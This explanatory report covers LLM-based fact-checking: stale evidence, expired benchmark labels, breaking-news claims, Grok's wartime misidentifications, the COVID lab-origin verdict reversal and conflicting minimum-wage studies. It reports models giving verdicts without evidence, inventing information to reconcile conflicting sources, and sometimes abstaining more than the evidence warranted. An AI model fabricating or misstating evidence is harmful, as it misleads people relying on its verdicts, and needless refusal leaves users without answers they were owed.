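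Those comparisons do not prove that reading the page prevents the error, since models may skip pages more often on questions that are hard for other reasons. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a direct test with about 50 false claims, each naming an athlete's former club. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of the 50 when it had to search, and none when the athlete's Wikipedia page was in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 when it had to search and 1 of 50 with the page in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page, down from 16.

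The researchers examined the layers of three of the models to study failures that persist when the page is in the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest after each one. The prompts first gave the old club as the answer, as a false claim would, and then supplied the page naming the new one. When Qwen3 8B failed, the new club ranked higher early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had strengthened the new answer but had not weakened the old one enough. The researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the output would change, so these results describe the failure but do not establish its cause.

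These results matter for pipeline design because VeriScore and PASS-FC both give the judge model titles and snippets instead of full pages. For a claim whose truth can change, the pipeline should open the page and give the judge the relevant text. It should also check such claims one at a time. When Walters and colleagues hid one outdated line in a list of true ones and asked models whether the list was accurate, the models failed to pick out that line in 2% to 33% of cases.

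### Evidence from after the claim's date

Preferring the newest evidence prevents outdated answers about the present, but it causes errors when an old claim is judged by later events. In *CAAFC*, a pipeline built by Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), the search step gathers evidence from both the claim's date and the present and sorts it by time. One of their test claims, from October 2020, was that Joe and Jill Biden's income had increased recently. Two of three language models accepted it because the couple's income rose in 2023. The relevant figures show a drop, from $11 million in 2017 to about $1 million in 2019.

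Eldifrawi and colleagues also used their new evidence to look for faults in existing test sets. They selected claims for which all three models, given the new evidence, rejected the human verdict that the test set treats as correct. After inspecting these cases, they attributed the conflict to original evidence that was outdated or lacked context. They counted 57 such "chronological mismatches" among 500 claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers had already rated. They found 73 among 733 in CoverBench and 245 among 5,000 in FACTors.

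These counts are a poor measure of how many labels had expired. One of the mismatches concerned whether a footballer was 172 or 173 cm tall. Another concerned the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks do not protect the public from the coronavirus. AVeriTeC's label was "true", based on evidence from 2020. The new evidence, from 2021, confirmed that he had discouraged the public from wearing masks and also showed that officials later reversed the guidance. All three models then marked the claim false, although the reversal did not change what he had said earlier. In a third case, about ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19, the drug's effect had not changed, but later trials had provided clearer evidence of it.

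Eldifrawi and colleagues reported that deleting the mismatches raised accuracy from 78% to 88% on AVeriTeC, with smaller gains on the other two sets. But the cases had been selected because three models' verdicts differed from the labels, and one of those models also produces CAAFC's verdicts. Deleting 57 wrong answers out of 500 raises a score from 78% to 88% by arithmetic alone, and the same calculation reproduces the other two gains. Three human annotators compared the evidence for 100 of the cases and tended to prefer the new evidence, but fuller and more recent evidence can still describe the wrong date.

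*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by barring systems that use its benchmark from consulting any source published after the claim appeared. This excludes reports of later events and the fact-checkers' own articles, which would give the system the verdict it is supposed to work out.

A model barred from using later sources may still have learned from them in training. Rothermel and colleagues therefore add 1,000 dated claims to their collection every quarter, drawn from the work of professional fact-checkers, and had reached 25,000 by the first quarter of 2026. When they tested models without search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before the end of a model's training data to above 0.8 on later ones. On their scale, always answering "not enough information" gives an error of at most 1, so the models had lost much of their advantage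 over that answer. The error also rose for text claims alone, so the growing share of videos does not explain the increase. The researchers conclude that in general only the newest quarter is suitable for comparing models.

Outside a test, a fact-checking system should select evidence by the period it describes rather than by its publication date. Official figures often come out weeks after the period they cover, so excluding every source published after the claim would discard good evidence. For a claim made in 2020, a 2021 report on incomes in 2019 is relevant, but a report on incomes in 2023 is not.

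### Gold labels that have expired

A benchmark's gold labels go out of date, as a chatbot's answers do. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populated country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in five widely used sets. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched for the current answers and compared them with the gold labels.

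| Benchmark | Released | Changeable questions whose label was out of date in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These shares cover only the changeable questions, so the effect on a benchmark's total score is smaller. The automatic search was right in about 90% of manually checked cases, so the shares are approximate and some apparent changes will be search errors.

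Outdated labels penalise the most up-to-date models. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 8% to 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. Old evidence stored with a question can make the problem worse. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage that BoolQ supplies with each question, the models' answers moved towards the outdated labels.

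Attaching a reference time to each label prevents most of this. "China" can remain the correct answer for an earlier date, as long as the system being tested is also given that date. The system then needs evidence from that date, which becomes harder to find as websites change. JSFactCheckBench's public release includes the passages its annotators quoted but only links to the full pages, so someone who repeats the test in a few years may find different text there.

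The alternative is to keep producing new labels, and the cost depends on who judges the claims. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to check it from scratch. Rothermel and colleagues convert verdicts that professional fact-checkers have already published, so they spend only about $660 on commercial models for each quarter's 1,000 claims, plus computing time on their own machines. Their method cannot label claims that no fact-checker has examined, which include most of what chatbots write.

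## Judging events while the evidence is still arriving

Stating a reference time does not settle a claim if the evidence has yet to arrive, as with the claim about last week's restaurant closures. Wars, disasters and new diseases produce many such claims, and people most want them checked in the first hours, when little evidence is available.

### What judge models do without evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether judge models withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing. They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, which pairs each claim with questions about it and answers that annotators found on the web. In one condition, the model received those answers mixed with answers written for other claims. In the other, it received only answers written for other claims, which a word-matching search had chosen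 for their similarity to the claim. The prompt told the model to use only the passages and to return "not enough information" if they did not settle the claim.

When given borrowed passages instead of the real evidence, the smaller of two Qwen 3.5 models still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger decided 21. Most of these verdicts were "refuted". They were more accurate than guesses would be: 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the gold label, and no label covers more than 35% of the sample. Some of the borrowed passages probably did bear on the claim, and the models may also have remembered the answer and used it despite the instruction. Pavlíček and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, so they do not count every decided verdict as an error. With breaking news, a model cannot remember the answer, because the event happened after its training ended.

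Some verdicts came from misreading. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one of the borrowed passages was a note that an unrelated statement came from a prank website called React 365. In a more elaborate set-up, two model roles quoted this note as refuting the claim, and a third accepted it. Software had confirmed that the quotation was genuine but could not detect that the note was about something else.

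A model can also give a verdict when a search finds nothing. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with planted errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 697 claims from the stories and searched Google for each one. The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them.

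Only 10 of the 74 assessments were wrong, but 532 of the 697 claims were false, so a model that guessed "false" would usually be right. Yao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o guessed this way because their prompt introduced "related search snippets" but gave an empty list, which may have suggested that the event never happened. The results for the 165 true claims fit this suspicion, since GPT-4o judged 143 of them correctly without search and only 112 with it. A search also returns nothing in the first minutes after a real event, so a model that guesses this way would call the event false.

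A designer can prevent this with a line of code that returns "unresolved" whenever the search finds nothing, without consulting the judge model. Irrelevant results are harder to handle, and they caused more of the errors. Across all 697 claims, search raised the number of wrong assessments from 33 to 92, and Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 to irrelevant results. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check that each passage concerns the same event, place and time as the claim.

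Switching to a more cautious model is of limited help. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the real evidence, the larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, and matched fewer gold labels (156 against 186). One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information", while the annotators and the smaller model accepted the claim. The larger model gave that answer more often in both conditions but was no better at distinguishing between them. A different prompt might change this, since the researchers had developed theirs with the smaller model.

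### Grok in two wars

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, replies to users of X who tag it under a post. Many people used it to check footage during the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 450,000 Grok posts from 12 to 15 June for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. A language model classed nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and about half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

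DFRLab did not grade all 130,000 posts, so the study gives no overall error rate. Its most detailed figures concern one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. It both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute. It also placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and reported seeing place names that were not in the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began to cite the note within about a minute of the note's earliest recorded appearance. Its accuracy then improved, though some replies still called the video real.

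A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic in several replies, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had accurately reported strikes on Israel, but their reports were not evidence that the video was authentic. This is the same mistake as with React 365, and it is easier to make in a war, when many accurate reports cover the same subject as a fake video.

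Grok could also decline to give a verdict. A post with more than four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

The errors returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 160 children and five staff members. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) reports that when users asked about footage of the strike, Grok attributed it to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also misidentified photographs of the victims' graves as being from Jakarta. It described an AI-generated video of falling missiles as real Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, and linked the same video to Gaza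 when asked in Arabic. ASL19 picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Grok did better when a human had already checked the claim. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that traced the school footage to Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts three mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 has an interest in this finding, and the number of mentions does not measure the accuracy of Grok's replies.

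Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, tested this more directly. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model initially treated a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real, but all three corrected this after the fact-check was published. Two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth as real after publication. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor of New York.

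Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its figures. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But that retest came after the fact-checks were public, so it does not show how Gemini would have answered on the first day. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the same limit applies because somebody had already identified those stories as false.

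Copying a published fact-check would count as verdict leakage in a benchmark, but it is useful to a reader who wants an answer, as long as the fact-check is right.

### The laboratory-origin claim

On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News viewers that the virus behind COVID-19 was "a man-made virus created in the lab". The next day, PolitiFact rated this claim "Pants on Fire", its harshest grade. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) wrote that the virus's genetic structure "rules out" laboratory manipulation.

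On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook went further and began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". The dated log in Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, lists this claim among "debunked" ones, next to the claim that vaccines cause autism. Accounts that repeatedly shared such claims risked removal.

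Both decisions lasted less than a year. On 17 May 2021, PolitiFact withdrew its verdict and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". On 26 May, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations". Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook's change came as President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin. Neither organization cited a new discovery about the virus in its notice. PolitiFact said it made the change because more people now disputed what its expert sources had asserted.

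Official bodies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2023, the office that oversees American intelligence reported that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection. Almost all the agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. In January 2025, the CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Five months later, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without records that China had not shared.

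The dispute has since extended to how the agencies reached their views. In June 2026, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had influenced the assessments (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). In November, a retired CIA officer challenged her office's position that it could not release more records, according to a report written for a campaign group that seeks their release (Kamb, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, 2026).

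Part of PolitiFact's fact-check was reasonable in September 2020 and has held up well. Yan had not shown that anyone made the virus, and most experts who had spoken publicly favoured an animal origin. PolitiFact's mistake was to treat this as proof that her claim was false. One paper Funke cited stated flatly that the virus was not a laboratory construct, but other sources were more careful. Fauci had described evidence "leaning toward" that conclusion, and a WHO spokeswoman had called an animal origin "likely". "Rules out" was therefore too strong even when the fact-check was published. If PolitiFact had rated the claim "unsupported", which is roughly the position it later took, it would have had little to withdraw.

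Claim extraction could have helped too. "The virus came from a lab" can mean that scientists engineered it, that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, or that someone released it on purpose. Funke's article mentions that an accidental escape remained possible, but a reader who saw only the "Pants on Fire" label could easily have missed this. Today the intelligence agencies mostly reject the claim that the virus was engineered and disagree about whether it escaped by accident, so one verdict for all three claims would still be wrong.

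Facebook had less excuse, because it acted five months later and its rule removed posts instead of only labelling them. Removing a claim also removes the discussion in which somebody might point out that the evidence is weaker than the platform assumed.

### Giving a provisional verdict

A pipeline should abstain if it finds no evidence, if its passages concern a different event, or if every report goes back to one source. Ten articles that repeat one restaurant owner's remark amount to one piece of evidence. When independent evidence points one way but the record that would settle the claim has yet to appear, the pipeline can give a provisional verdict. It should put the date beside the label, because people will share a screenshot of the label without the article.

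The pipeline should also name the evidence that would change its answer. This tells readers what to watch for, and it makes it harder for the checker to raise the standard of proof later to protect the first verdict. For the virus, such evidence could have been an infected animal carrying a close ancestor, or laboratory records showing that researchers held one. For the restaurant closures, the published result might read:

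> This claim is unresolved as of 15 June. Two of the five owners told reporters that the wage rise forced them to close, and we have found no financial accounts or court filings. Filings that show profits before the rise and losses from wages after it would support the claim. Debts that were unpayable before the rise would count against it. We will check again on 15 July, or sooner if a filing appears.

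How soon to recheck a claim depends on how fast the evidence is arriving. A month is fine for bankruptcy filings, but a video from a war may need rechecking within the hour. The deciding document can appear the day after a scheduled check, so the pipeline should also watch for events that call for a recheck, such as a Community Note, an official report or a correction by a newspaper it cited. Each recheck should cover the whole answer, since a model can fix one error and add another, as Grok did with Mamdani.

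When a verdict changes, readers of the old one need to hear about it. PolitiFact handled the page itself well by adding a dated note at the top, explaining the reason and keeping the original text below. But people who had seen the rating in September had no reason to return to the page in May. Facebook already had a way to reach such readers. From April 2020, it sent messages to users who had liked, reacted to or commented on COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed as harmful. Its announcement of 26 May does not mention any message to people whose posts it had removed under the abandoned rule. A service that keeps a list of who received a verdict can use it to send them the revision.

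The revision also needs to reach chatbots that repeat the verdict. Publishers who mark up a fact-check in ClaimReview, a format that lets search engines and apps read the claim and the verdict, should update the markup along with the article. Some corrections will still not reach chatbots, because some fact-checking organisations block the programs that AI companies use to read websites. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of these organisations blocked them and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

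### The cost of waiting

Abstaining has drawbacks. Families of the children killed in Minab had an interest in quick confirmation that the footage was real, and every hour without it gave the story about Peshawar more time to spread. Abstaining can also be more cautious than the evidence requires. When users asked about an altered photograph of a White House dinner in September 2026, Grok called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Copilot avoided Grok's error but could have told its users more based on the available evidence.

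In a 2024 experiment with news headlines, DeVerna and colleagues found that people became more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT's verdict on it was "unsure". This is a reason to explain what evidence is missing, as in the restaurant example, instead of giving only an "unsure" verdict. However, the experiment did not test whether such an explanation removes the effect.

A simple calculation shows when an early verdict is worth the risk. Let $p$ be the probability that the verdict is right, $B$ the good that a right verdict does compared with waiting, and $C$ the harm that a wrong one does. Publishing early is better on average if

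$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the pipeline should wait until it is more than 80% sure. The smaller Qwen model, whose verdicts without the real evidence matched the gold label 63% of the time, would fall well short of that threshold. If a report says a dam has burst upstream, a provisional warning may be justified even when the report is more likely wrong than right, because people can leave and come back if it proves false. An accusation of murder against a named person needs far more than 80% certainty.

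The threshold also depends on the verdict's consequences. Deleting posts and closing accounts requires stronger evidence than labelling, because a mistake does less harm when it is a label that shows its date and that readers can dispute. Facebook applied its most severe measure to a claim that it would have been premature even to label "false".

None of this works if $p$ is just a judge model's self-reported confidence. A better estimate is the share of the pipeline's past provisional verdicts at a given confidence level that survived later rechecks. The operator should track this share separately for different subjects, because a pipeline that is reliable on election results may be poor at identifying war footage.

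## Weighing evidence when studies or sources conflict

More evidence does not always settle a claim. Economists have studied for decades whether minimum wage increases put low-wage workers out of work, and a search still returns serious studies on both sides. A fact-checking pipeline has to identify what the disagreement is about before it can weight each study.

### Conflict over one fact and conflict between a claim's parts

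*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of conflict. Evidence-level conflict occurs when retrieved documents contradict each other on the same fact. Aggregation-level conflict occurs when a pipeline splits a claim into parts and the verdicts on those parts support different verdicts on the whole claim.

Their example is a post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the expected number. A widely shared headline presents the study as vindicating opponents of the vaccines, while epidemiologists and the journal that published the study say it shows no causal link. This is an evidence-level conflict. Splitting the post into separate claims produces an aggregation-level conflict, because the evidence may support the claim that excess deaths rose and refute the claim that vaccines caused the rise.

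Better evidence can resolve the dispute over what the study found, but not the mismatch between the post's parts, because the verdicts on both may already be right. To handle that mismatch, the pipeline has to identify which part makes the post's main point, or publish a verdict on each. Readers of this post will remember the accusation against the vaccines, so a middle grade such as "half true" would mislead them.

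### How CoVer weighs documents

CoVer takes up to ten pieces of evidence. A language model reads each one separately and records whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also gives each piece four scores between 0 and 1:

- directness, or whether the piece addresses the claim's central point
- alignment, or whether its people, dates, places and numbers match the claim's
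- reliability, which the model judges from cues such as the source's web address
- informativeness, which is low for bare headlines and repeated rumours.

The quality $q_i$ of a piece is the average of its four scores. The program adds up the quality on each side:

$$A_{\text{support}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{supporting}} q_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{refute}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{refuting}} q_i$$

The side with the larger total wins, and a tie counts as "refuted". The program discards the losing side and any weak evidence, and the model then checks whether the remaining evidence establishes the claim. If it doesn't, CoVer answers "refuted", even if the evidence is only insufficient. A "supported" verdict must also pass a final check, which rejects evidence that only quotes the claim or concerns a different person, time or place.

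Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on Community Notes from X. They collected 33,686 posts on which contributors disagreed, with one note calling the post misleading and another defending it, and derived the correct verdicts mainly from users' ratings of the notes. CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 82.8% for Confact, an earlier method that accounts for each source's credibility, but the difference was not statistically significant.

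CoVer's accuracy on this test also overstates how well it performs, because "refuted" is the correct label for 81.5% of the posts and a program that always gave that answer would score almost as well. CoVer recognised only 31% of the posts whose correct label was "supported", while Confact recognised 66%. CoVer did much better on a separate task, predicting which notes users had rated helpful, where it scored 88.5%. The best of four rivals that made as many model calls scored 78.0%.

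CoVer's rules for ties and insufficient evidence, along with its final check, all make a "refuted" verdict more likely. That may suit viral posts, most of which were misleading in this collection, but it works badly for contested claims because "refuted" would present an open question as settled.

### Four causes of apparent conflict

Two of the researchers also read a sample of the posts to see how the notes conflicted. In a third of the cases, the writer of the defending note argued only that the post needed no correction, for example because it was satire or opinion. In others, the writers relied on sources of unequal authority, used different dates or definitions, or linked evidence to the wrong event.

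When documents do seem to disagree about a fact, a pipeline can look for four causes:

| Cause | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Different dates | One page gives the minimum wage as $16.50 and another as $17 | Use the evidence that describes the claim's period |
| Different populations or definitions | One study covers restaurant workers and another covers all low-paid workers | Report each finding with its scope, and match the claim to that scope |
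| Unequal quality | A headline misreports a study | Read the original and drop the headline |
| Real scientific disagreement | Competent teams dispute how to measure the same effect | Report both results and the reason they differ |

An automated fact-checker should check for real disagreement last, after checking whether the sources measure the same thing. Two figures for the warming that greenhouse gases have caused, 0.45°C and 0.8°C, could both be right if they cover different periods. A pipeline that reported "scientists disagree" without checking the periods would make the science look less certain than it is.

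### Two studies of Seattle's minimum wage

Seattle raised its minimum wage from $9.47 an hour to as much as $11 in April 2015, and to as much as $13 in January 2016. Two studies of the effects came out about a week apart in June 2017. *Seattle's Minimum Wage Experience 2015-16*, by Reich, Allegretto and Godoey at the University of California, Berkeley, found higher pay and no job losses. *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment*, by Jardim, Long and colleagues at the University of Washington, found that the rise to $13 had cut hours so much that low-paid workers earned less overall.

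| | Berkeley | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs covered | Food services | All industries, jobs paying under $19 an hour |
| Data | A quarterly census of employment and wages | State unemployment insurance records, which include hours |
| Measure of employment | Number of jobs | Hours worked and number of jobs |
| Hourly or total pay | Pay rose | Hourly pay rose about 3%, but earnings fell by an average of $125 a month |
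| Employment | No job losses found | Hours fell 9.4% and jobs fell 6.8% |

The Berkeley and Washington teams both used synthetic controls, comparing Seattle with a weighted mix of other places whose earlier trends resembled Seattle's. The details of the Berkeley method come from slides published by the Utah Legislature, and the exact Washington percentages come from a passage of the paper quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *Seattle minimum wage boost reduced hours and jobs among low skilled workers* (2017).

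The teams agree on the question they both studied. When Jardim and colleagues counted restaurant jobs at all wage levels, they too found an effect of about zero. They found larger losses when they looked only at low-paid restaurant jobs, or when they measured hours instead of jobs. A restaurant that shortens every shift keeps the same number of workers, so a count of jobs would not show the change. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from which workers the teams studied and whether they measured jobs or hours.

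But the teams' choices also reflect a dispute about method. Jardim and colleagues argue that restaurants are a poor stand-in for low-paid work, because many restaurant workers earn well above the minimum and including them pulls the estimate towards zero. Their own method can count a raise as a lost job, because a job whose pay rises from $18 to $20 leaves the group under $19. They acknowledge that this could exaggerate the losses, though they report similar results with other cut-offs.

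Seattle's economy made the problem harder. In a letter about the Washington study, the Berkeley team's lead author, Reich (2017), pointed out that unemployment in the city had fallen to 2.6% and private-sector wages were growing faster in the Seattle area than in the rest of the state. Employers raise pay to attract staff in a boom whether or not the law changes, so researchers have to estimate how many jobs would have come to pay more than $19 an hour anyway. American Action Forum's *Dueling Studies of Seattle’s Minimum Wage Hike* (2017) also treats the fast-growing labour market as central to a fair comparison.

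The studies' funding also gives no easy reason to dismiss either result. Seattle's City Council had backed the minimum wage rise, yet it commissioned the Washington study, according to KUOW's *Minimum wage increase hurt Seattle's low wage workers, study says*. Reich said the city had not paid for the Berkeley report, though it had hired his research centre in 2014 to review earlier studies.

Later work narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a revised paper, Jardim and colleagues estimated that hours fell by 6–7%. In *Minimum Wage Increases and Individual Employment Trajectories* (2018), Jardim, Long and colleagues followed people already in low-wage jobs before a rise and found that they gained an average of $8 to $12 a week. Both findings could be true if employers kept experienced staff and hired fewer newcomers, a possibility the team had raised in 2017. The Berkeley researchers later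 studied six cities and, according to Urban@UW, again found higher food-service pay without widespread job losses.

For the claim that Seattle's rise to $13 put low-wage workers out of work, a pipeline might publish this:

> Researchers disagree about the effects of the rise. Two teams studied it, and neither found fewer restaurant jobs overall. One team studied only food services. The other also studied all jobs paying under $19 an hour and estimated that total hours fell by 6–7%, down from its first estimate of about 9%. People who already had low-paid jobs earned slightly more on average, so any losses may have fallen on people looking for work.

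The same evidence is weaker support for claims about other cities. Jardim and colleagues warn that Seattle started from what had been the highest state minimum wage in the country, so a smaller rise from a lower level might have different effects.

### Why counting documents misleads

A judge model that receives ten search results can easily treat the more common answer as the better supported one. In the Seattle dispute, the John Locke Foundation, KUOW, MPR News' *Opponents of $15 minimum wage get new ammunition with Seattle study* (2017) and EconoFact's *What Does the Seattle Experience Teach Us About Minimum Wages?* all describe the Washington study, which makes five documents with the paper itself. If the search also finds the Berkeley paper and an Associated Press report on it, a majority vote favours the finding of job losses by five to two, although each side has only one study. A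 query about restaurant workers could easily produce the opposite majority.

Weighting documents by quality does not prevent the same data from being counted more than once. Suppose a method like CoVer's gave each paper a quality of 0.9 and each page about a paper 0.4. The Washington side would total 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, and the Berkeley side 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The model scores each document separately, so it cannot detect that all five Washington documents rest on the same data.

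The pipeline should group documents by the study or record behind them and weigh each group once, using the latest version of that study or record. News reports can help it find a study but shouldn't add to the study's weight. It needs the latest version because old reports still contain figures that were later revised. For example, the John Locke Foundation's page gives the 9.4% fall in hours, not the revised 6–7%.

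Headlines often leave out the scope of a finding. The Associated Press headline says Seattle's law "hasn't cut jobs", while the article explains that the study covered food service. A judge that read only this headline and KUOW's would see two contradictory claims about the whole city.

Counting studies also has limits, because studies can overlap. The Berkeley team's six-city study includes Seattle again, so it adds less independent evidence than a new team's study of other cities would.

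### Whether models report the conflicts they read

Language models often fail to point out a conflict between sources even when they are given both sides. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 677 questions built from fact-checking data on climate and health. For 269 of the questions, the supplied passages give conflicting answers. The researchers asked eight models to answer from the passages and checked which pairs of conflicting answers each response presented as conflicting.

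With an ordinary prompt, the models reported between 38% (GPT-4o) and 68% (o3) of the conflicts. Telling them to look for conflicts raised every model's figure by 8 to 28 points. The instruction helped least on questions where only some of the answers conflict, raising the average from 46% to 53%. It also slightly lowered answer quality on questions without conflicts. Newer models may do better, but explicitly asking for conflicts takes little effort and is still worth testing.

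Nachshoni and colleagues also examined 160 responses by hand and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the responses with errors, the model gave only one of the conflicting answers. In 17% it merged the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it made up information to reconcile them. Averaging the two Seattle results would be just as misleading, because the studies measured different groups of jobs.

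In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The model first labels each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, and notes its key fact and the quality of its source. It then classifies the whole set as no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, or misinformation. Finally, it writes an answer with citations, or declines to answer if the documents are insufficient.

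The training made the models much better at deciding when to refuse a question. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. Without the training, no model scored above 0.43, and with it every model scored at least 0.83. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the refusal examples in training and in the test came from the same earlier collection, though none appeared in both.

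When there was a right answer, the trained models reached it more often in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which is close to what chance would produce. Telling the models the correct type of conflict raised their score for handling it appropriately by an average of only 0.013. Giving them correct notes on each document improved every measure of grounding and citation. This suggests that builders should work on reading each document accurately before refining the categories of conflict.

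### Finding the consensus on a scientific claim

Some scientific claims have a settled answer that no single paper establishes. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ProClaim-eval, a test of such claims, from five databases that specialists maintain. It contains 718 claims in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as the claim that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B. The labels come from the specialists' records. For example, the claim that a planet exists is labeled "support" if the planet is confirmed, and "refute" if it was published but later work showed it to be a false detection.

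On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the label only 60.3% of the time when it had one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and 52.2% of the time when it had five abstracts from a search. In both conditions it rejected too many claims because it treated a lack of support as a refutation.

The researchers' own system, ProClaim, searches repeatedly and extracts facts from each paper. It stores every fact with its source and a note of whether the fact supports the claim, and a separate judge decides when there is enough evidence. ProClaim matched 73% of the labels across the five databases, while the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each matched 68% with the same paper-search tools. On a sample of 200 claims, a model matched 77% of the labels when it read the stored facts, 70% when it read the full papers where available, and 65% when it read only the abstracts.

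Storing each fact with its source would also help a pipeline to group reports of the same study. But ProClaim-eval does not test whether a system can recognise an open dispute, because it labels every claim "support" or "refute" and never counts "uncertain" as correct. A system could score well on it and still give a definite verdict on a disputed claim about the minimum wage.

### Errors of search and errors of judgement

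In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested whether a pipeline's errors come from missing evidence, which more searches might fix. They ran a pipeline with a small Qwen model on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. They first gave it small collections containing only the evidence that the test sets' annotators had used, so that almost any search would succeed.

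The pipeline made 78 errors, 62 of them on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence. In 56 of those 62, the judge received all of that evidence. Two occurred because the pipeline dropped part of the evidence before it reached the judge, and the other four were technical failures.

In 33 of the 56 cases, the pipeline answered "not enough information" although the annotators had reached a firm verdict. The judge abstained in 15 of these. In the other 18, the program's validation rules overturned a different verdict from the judge. One rule was meant to check who had made a quoted statement, but it was triggered by the word "states" in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states". A rule for conflicting evidence worked better: it overturned five verdicts, all of which were wrong. This rule withholds a firm verdict when the judge has marked passages on both sides, and rejects a verdict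 of conflict when the passages do not show one.

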